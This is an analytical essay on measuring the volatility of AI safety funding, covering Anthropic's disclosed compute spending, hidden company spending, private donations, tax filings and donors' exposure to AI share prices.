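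We can combine the prospectus and the July estimate if we assume what share of the bill was for research and development. The table multiplies the $8.945 billion by that assumed share and then by 6 percent.

| Assumed research share of the bill | Safety computing, first half of 2026, $ million | Same rate for a full year, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 134 | 268 |
| 50% | 268 | 537 |
| 75% | 403 | 805 |

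The calculation applies a July percentage to January through June, assumes every unit of computing costs the same, and leaves out salaries. The full-year figures are probably too low for 2026 because costs were rising quickly. Figures from an analysis of the filing (Parekh 2026, in *AI*) imply a bill of about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. Even the lowest row is more than eight times the 2023 headcount-based estimate for four companies combined, though that estimate allowed little for computing.

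Parekh reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose 300 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the share of those costs that went to safety had stayed constant, spending on safety computing would have quadrupled, a log change of 1.39. That is larger than either of Coefficient's log changes, but volatility can't be measured from a single change. An analyst would need the safety share for several years, and the only published figure covers part of one month.

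The filing's tone is weaker evidence than its numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A prospectus has to appeal to investors, who may see those costs as reducing profit. In a report for regulators or the public, a company has reason to make the same costs look large. An analyst should avoid taking one year's figure from a prospectus and the next year's from a report of that kind.

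### Combining visible and hidden spending

Even without a hidden series, it's possible to work out how much one could change the result. In a given year, the total's proportional change is roughly a weighted average of the changes in its visible and hidden parts, and the weights are their shares of the money. This gives a formula for its variance:

variance of the total's change ≈ w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

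Here w is the visible share of all spending, a and b are the standard deviations of yearly changes in visible and hidden spending, and r is the correlation between those changes. Suppose a quarter of spending is visible (w = 0.25), with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2.

1. The visible part contributes 0.25² × 0.4² = 0.0100.
2. The hidden part contributes 0.75² × 0.2² = 0.0225.
3. If the two change independently, r is zero and the third term disappears. The variance is 0.0325, and its square root is 0.18.
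4. If r is 0.8, the third term adds 0.0240. The variance is 0.0565, and its square root is 0.24.

In both cases, total funding for the field is much less volatile than the visible funding, which has a volatility of 0.4. The correlation could also be negative, for example if companies hire researchers away from nonprofits, which then need smaller grants. If r were −0.5, the volatility of total funding would be 0.13.

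A visible share of 0.25 is possible for 2026, though it is at the low end of what the Anthropic figures support. If visible funding is the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit, and four companies each spend what the table above gives for Anthropic, the visible share would be between 0.24 and 0.48. It would be higher if the other companies spend less on safety than Anthropic, which nobody outside them can check. Hidden spending probably matters more now than it did in 2023. For that year, the roughly $83 million on philanthropic lists and the $32 million headcount estimate give a visible share of 0.72. At that share, with a and b as before and no correlation, the field's volatility would be 0.29.

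The effect reverses if hidden spending is volatile enough. The next table keeps w at 0.25 and a at 0.4.

| Volatility of hidden spending (b) | Total if r = 0 | Total if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hidden spending makes the total more volatile than the visible part when b is above about 0.52 with no correlation, or about 0.42 with a correlation of 0.8.

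A coordinated slowdown of AI development could cause changes that large. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* predicts that its numbers will shift if companies agree to one. Suppose visible funders give $250 million every year, while companies spend $750 million on safety, double that for one year during a slowdown, and then return to $750 million. The total rises from $1 billion to $1.75 billion and then falls back. Its log changes are 0.56 and −0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.79, even though visible funding stays constant. The formula gives a slightly low 0.74 because it holds the shares fixed, while the hidden share rises from 75 to 86 percent during the slowdown.

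A slowdown needn't produce such a sharp peak. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra safety computing from its customers or from capability research. Under the model's baseline assumptions, the computing taken from customers for safety is concentrated earlier than customers' own use. The safety share would start high and decline, but if total computing kept growing, the amount used for safety might stay fairly level. This result is theoretical and doesn't predict what companies will do.

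The correlation is as uncertain as b. Some philanthropic money, including gifts from AI companies' staff and founders, depends on the value of those companies, so a fall in valuations could reduce both parts of the total. But Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as Parekh notes, and could keep paying its researchers for a long time after a fall in its share price. It has also committed about $800 billion to future computing. Those contracts make its total bill hard to cut, which could protect safety work or create pressure to cut computing that doesn't bring in revenue.

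### What companies would need to disclose

To fill the gap in the data, a company would have to publish its yearly safety spending in dollars, not only as a percentage. It would also have to list staff and computing separately and state how it divides the cost of shared work. It should separate research from monitoring and misuse filters, so that an analyst can apply either a narrow or a broad definition of safety to every company. Grants to outside researchers need their own line because funders' lists already include some of them. For instance, the 2024 tally includes OpenAI's $10 million in Superalignment grants.

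Dean and Larsen describe a way to track computing use that companies could adapt. A company would log the chip-hours and purpose of every job, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that aren't capabilities research. Reporting this often would average out the effect of a large training run, which an eight-day sample can't do.

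An outside auditor would then check the figures. Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could keep the error near 6 percent even if companies were trying hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough for their aim, which is to verify a slowdown. But if the error is a share of all computing, it is larger than the 4 percent their example gives to non-capabilities research, and it would hide a yearly change in safety spending. An audit for measuring volatility would have to check the safety category separately.

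Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data and have them monitor measures such as how it divides its computing power. They could verify a yearly safety figure if the company produced one. Other companies would have to use the same definition, and any company that changed its definition would need to restate its figures for earlier years.

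Restating earlier years would also make the data useful sooner. If companies started with 2026 and reported only new years, an analyst would need to wait for the 2031 figures to compute five yearly changes. If they also reported 2023 to 2025, years for which Parekh already gives Anthropic's revenue, the analyst could do so with the 2028 figures.

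## Private donations outside the databases

The best-known funders' totals for 2025 leave out at least $60 million, and perhaps as much as $380 million, that private donors gave to AI safety. Private donors, unlike AI companies, usually know exactly how much they gave to safety, but many don't have to publish the amount and some prefer not to.

### Why gifts go missing

Some donors want to stay anonymous, like the two who offered Lightcone Commons at least $5 million between them. Others pool their money through groups like the Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety work in Asia and Europe. Astralis has well over a dozen donors and publishes no totals on its website. Manifund found Astralis's figures in an August 2026 job posting, which listed more than $60 million so far that year and a plan to reach about $100 million.

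Longview Philanthropy mostly recommends grants for its clients to pay, so a grant it arranged may not appear on any public list. A staff member wrote that Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Coefficient Giving also advises donors other than Good Ventures. The post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions dozens of them, some with billions to give, whose grants add to the money from Good Ventures.

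A few funds publish too little data to show a yearly change. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), Manifund estimates $25 million for 2026 in its Trace database but expects $40 million in its funder bulletin, based on private communications. The bulletin lists Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, at $30 million for 2025 and $100 million for 2026. The 2026 figure is the most Macroscopic plans to give across all its focus areas, including animal welfare, so the increase for AI safety could be much smaller.

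In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not named the recipients. By contrast, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) identifies 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million for community work. Without a similar list for AI resilience, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $130 million fits a definition of AI safety.

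Gifts of shares can go untracked for longer. KQED reported that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit they have not identified. The transfer is not yet a grant for AI safety, and if it leads to one, outsiders would not know whose grant list to check.

### What tax filings recover

Each year, most US charities file a public tax return, Form 990. It reports the charity's income, expenses and assets, and names most US organisations to which it gave more than $5,000. Private foundations file a version that lists all their grants. The public copy of an ordinary charity's return omits its donors' names, so the filings reveal much more about grants from organisations than about gifts from individuals.

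Tax returns can help correct estimates of grant spending. The 2024 grant tally includes an estimate of $5.0 million for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page built from the nonprofit's tax returns, shows expenses of $17.4 million that year. FLI reports that 49 percent of its 2024 spending went to other organisations, which comes to about $8.5 million.

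The filings arrive late, though. A charity that uses the calendar year has until mid-May of the following year to file and can extend the deadline to mid-November, so a grant made in January 2025 may not be disclosed for 22 months. Some funders never file, including Macroscopic, which is Swiss, and Astralis, which is based in Britain and Sweden. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund as a limited liability company owned by Anthropic, so the fund probably doesn't have to file a Form 990 either.

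Donor-advised funds add a further delay. A donor gives cash or shares to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later advises the sponsor on where to send the money. The deposit is a completed gift for tax purposes, but no working charity has received anything yet. When the sponsor makes a grant, its tax return lists the recipient but not the account the money came from. An analyst who counts both the deposit and the grant counts the same money twice.

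American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out around a quarter of their assets a year, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, and with no investment growth, a $100 million deposit would produce $25 million of grants in the first year and $19 million in the second. After four years, $32 million would still be in the account. The average includes accounts that pay out nothing, because the law sets no minimum payout. Anthropic's recent pledge of $50 million to a donor-advised fund for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits is a small example of the gap between money committed and money granted. Canelakes reports that the first grants totaled $500,000 and went to local causes such as a food bank.

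### A $665.8 million gift in cryptocurrency

The largest gift missing from the usual series is also the hardest to assign to a year. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. FLI's revenue that year was $549.5 million, $116 million less than the gift. Revenue on Form 990 is net of losses on assets sold during the year, so FLI probably sold most of the tokens in 2021 for less than they were worth when it received them. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* puts the proceeds at around $500 million. Buterin had expected FLI to raise no more than $10–25 million from the tokens.

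The Future of Life Institute ended 2021 with assets of $537.1 million. Its accounts show that it granted $372.7 million to other charities in 2022 and ended that year with net assets of $11.6 million. The grants explain about 70 percent of the drop, and investment losses may explain much of the rest.

The $372.7 million figure does not show how much money reached researchers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that it did limited fundraising in 2025 and covered its costs from "funds functioning as an endowment". Yet its audited accounts for that year show contributions of $45.2 million and net assets of only $4.3 million. The most likely explanation is that a related organisation has held the endowment since 2022 and passes money back to FLI as needed.

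The table shows how the choice of date affects yearly totals (in millions of dollars) for a field that otherwise receives $100 million every year from 2020 to 2022. The "spent" rows use FLI's total expenses for 2021 ($16.1 million) and its program costs for 2022 ($5.1 million), whether or not the money came from Buterin.

| When the gift counts | 2021 | 2022 | Change in 2021 | Change in 2022 | Standard deviation of log changes |
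|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When given | 766 | 100 | +666% | −87% | 2.9 |
| When sold, for about $500 million | 600 | 100 | +500% | −83% | 2.5 |
| When spent, with all the 2022 grants | 116 | 478 | +16% | +312% | 0.90 |
| When spent, without the 2022 grants | 116 | 105 | +16% | −9% | 0.18 |

The last row is probably closest to what people working on AI safety experienced, though it leaves out any of the 2022 grants that reached them. Omitting the gift, as the grant tally did, gives a similar result for those two years but is less accurate later, when the money comes out of the endowment.

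FLI began 2025 with net assets of about $5.1 million, took in $45.4 million including interest, and finished with $4.3 million. It must have spent about $46 million, up from $17.4 million in 2024. Its public list of 2025 grants totals only $7.1 million. The other $39 million presumably went mostly to FLI's own campaigns and staff, and a series based on grant lists excludes it.

### Plans that came to nothing, and plans that grew

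Filling these gaps with the amounts donors said they would give can create false year-to-year changes. The Navigation Fund, for example, announced $20 million a year, but Manifund could find no trace of the money. An analyst who counted $20 million for 2024, then learned of the problem and left it out for 2025, would record a $20 million drop from a funder that may never have started giving.

Planned totals can also be far too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to give $14–28 million in its 2026 Main Round but recommended $63.1 million. Lightcone Commons expected $15–25 million for its first round and now expects about $45 million. SFF's recommended total was three times the midpoint of its estimate. That error, 1.1 in log terms, is three times SFF's measured volatility of 0.35, so a series that mixed planned totals with actual ones would mostly measure planning errors.

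Grant announcements can also run late. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, promised decisions on two AI safety funding calls by summer 2026 but had announced no recipients by 1 November.

### Giving that depends on AI share prices

Since Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, some of the largest pledges can be valued daily. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its October estimate on the latest private share price. Less than a month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion at the $83 offering price. The 40 percent increase came entirely from the change in share price. In its filing, the company describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

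Staff pledges, the company's matching gifts and its Public Benefit Fund form a separate pool. Canelakes reports that it was worth about $156 billion early in the first day of trading and $144 billion at the close two trading days later. Little of this money can be spent soon, because most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. None of the pledges reserves a portion for AI safety.

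The Public Benefit Fund could be more volatile than the shares it holds. It owns 5 percent of the company, and the board may add another 2 percent for each 50 percent rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the offering price. If the price rose 50 percent from that baseline and the board added the shares, the fund would own 7 percent of a company worth 1.5 times as much, and its value would rise by 110 percent.

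Annual giving depends as much on payout rates as on asset prices. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, values the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion, more than half of the $370 billion behind the projection of $37 billion a year in new giving. At the projection's payout rate of 10 percent, that stake would produce $22 billion a year. The foundation's current one-year goal is $1 billion, less than half of one percent of the stake's value.

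A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that wealthy Americans have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 percent of their wealth a year, despite public campaigns for more. At those rates, the same $370 billion would produce $3.7–5.6 billion a year for all causes. The contributor thinks the projection could also be much too low. The comparison isn't exact, because the historical rates describe personal wealth, while much of the new money already belongs to a foundation or has been pledged.

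Chen asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude's answer was 10 percent and that their own guess would have been higher. Nobody offered a measured figure for how exposed the field's funders are to such a loss. If, for example, half of the field's money rose and fell in proportion to AI share prices and the other half stayed constant, an 80 percent fall in those prices would cut total funding by 40 percent.

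Adding more donors would not remove this risk, because the effects of a shared cause, such as AI share prices, don't average out. Eight equal donors, each with a volatility of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.5 with the others, have a combined volatility of 0.30. Eighty such donors would still have a combined volatility of 0.28, and adding more would barely lower it.

Past figures can't show a risk that has only recently grown. Even if the risk were long-standing, a short record would probably not include a crash. A 10 percent chance of a crash over two years is about 5 percent a year, which leaves a 77 percent chance of no crash in five years. Coefficient Giving's measured volatility is 0.22. For a funder with the same ordinary volatility whose giving also fell by 80 percent in a crash, the long-run figure would be 0.42. If the crash cut its giving by 40 percent, the figure would be 0.25. This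 is close enough to 0.22 to make the risk look harmless, so the largest possible fall is worth reporting as well.

Donors can protect themselves by selling early and holding reserves. If a donor with $10 billion in AI shares gives $1 billion a year, an 80 percent crash would leave enough for two more years. If the donor had sold half the shares before the crash, the $5 billion in cash and $1 billion in remaining shares would last six years. FLI did something similar with its tokens, and its endowment was still funding its work four years later.

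Selling shares early to build a reserve is a good option for donors who are free to sell, and Coefficient's money has so far come overwhelmingly from Facebook shares anyway. This option doesn't yet help Anthropic's staff and founders, whose shares are locked up. Selling early also means giving up any later gains, which a donor who expects AI companies to keep growing may be unwilling to do. A reserve steadies funding only if the donor keeps spending from it in a bad year.

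A second reply, from one of Chen's commenters, is that money would be worth much less to the field after a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed. TNW argues the opposite, that a crash would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. Which of them is right depends on the cause of the crash, since the work would be less urgent after a technical slowdown but more urgent after a serious accident.

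### Bounds for 2025

The low estimate below counts only the money Longview says it directed to AI safety. It assumes that everything else either overlaps with that money or falls outside the field. The high estimate includes all of Longview's giving and counts Astralis's first $30 million entirely in 2025, although Astralis gave it over 18 months. It then doubles the subtotal to allow for unidentified donors. Figures are in millions of dollars.

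| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 75 |
| Macroscopic | 0 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | 0 | 30 |
| AISTOF | 0 | 15 |
| FLI, beyond its listed grants | 0 | 39 |
| Unidentified donors | 0 | 189 |
| Total | 60 | 378 |

The doubling is an assumption, but a much larger multiplier would be hard to justify. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a guess of less than $5 billion for all philanthropic funding of the field by mid-2026, and Trace had already found $2.8 billion by August.

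Coefficient Giving, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $387 million in 2025. They account for 87 percent of private giving under the low estimate of unrecorded giving and 51 percent under the high one. The next table applies the formula for combining visible and unrecorded giving, using the volatility of 0.28 measured for Coefficient and SFF together as the visible figure. In the steady case, unrecorded giving has a volatility of 0.1 and varies independently of visible giving. In the volatile case, it has a volatility of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.8 with visible giving, as it might if both depended on AI share prices.

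| Unrecorded giving in 2025 | Total volatility, steady case | Total volatility, volatile case |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| $378 million | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The limited evidence available suggests a positive correlation. Coefficient's commitments, Longview's AI giving and FLI's spending all at least doubled in 2025, but one year of shared growth can't show whether they would also fall together. More complete records of private giving would narrow the range in the table but would not add more years of data. The 0.28 is based on only two yearly changes, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.13 to 8.9.
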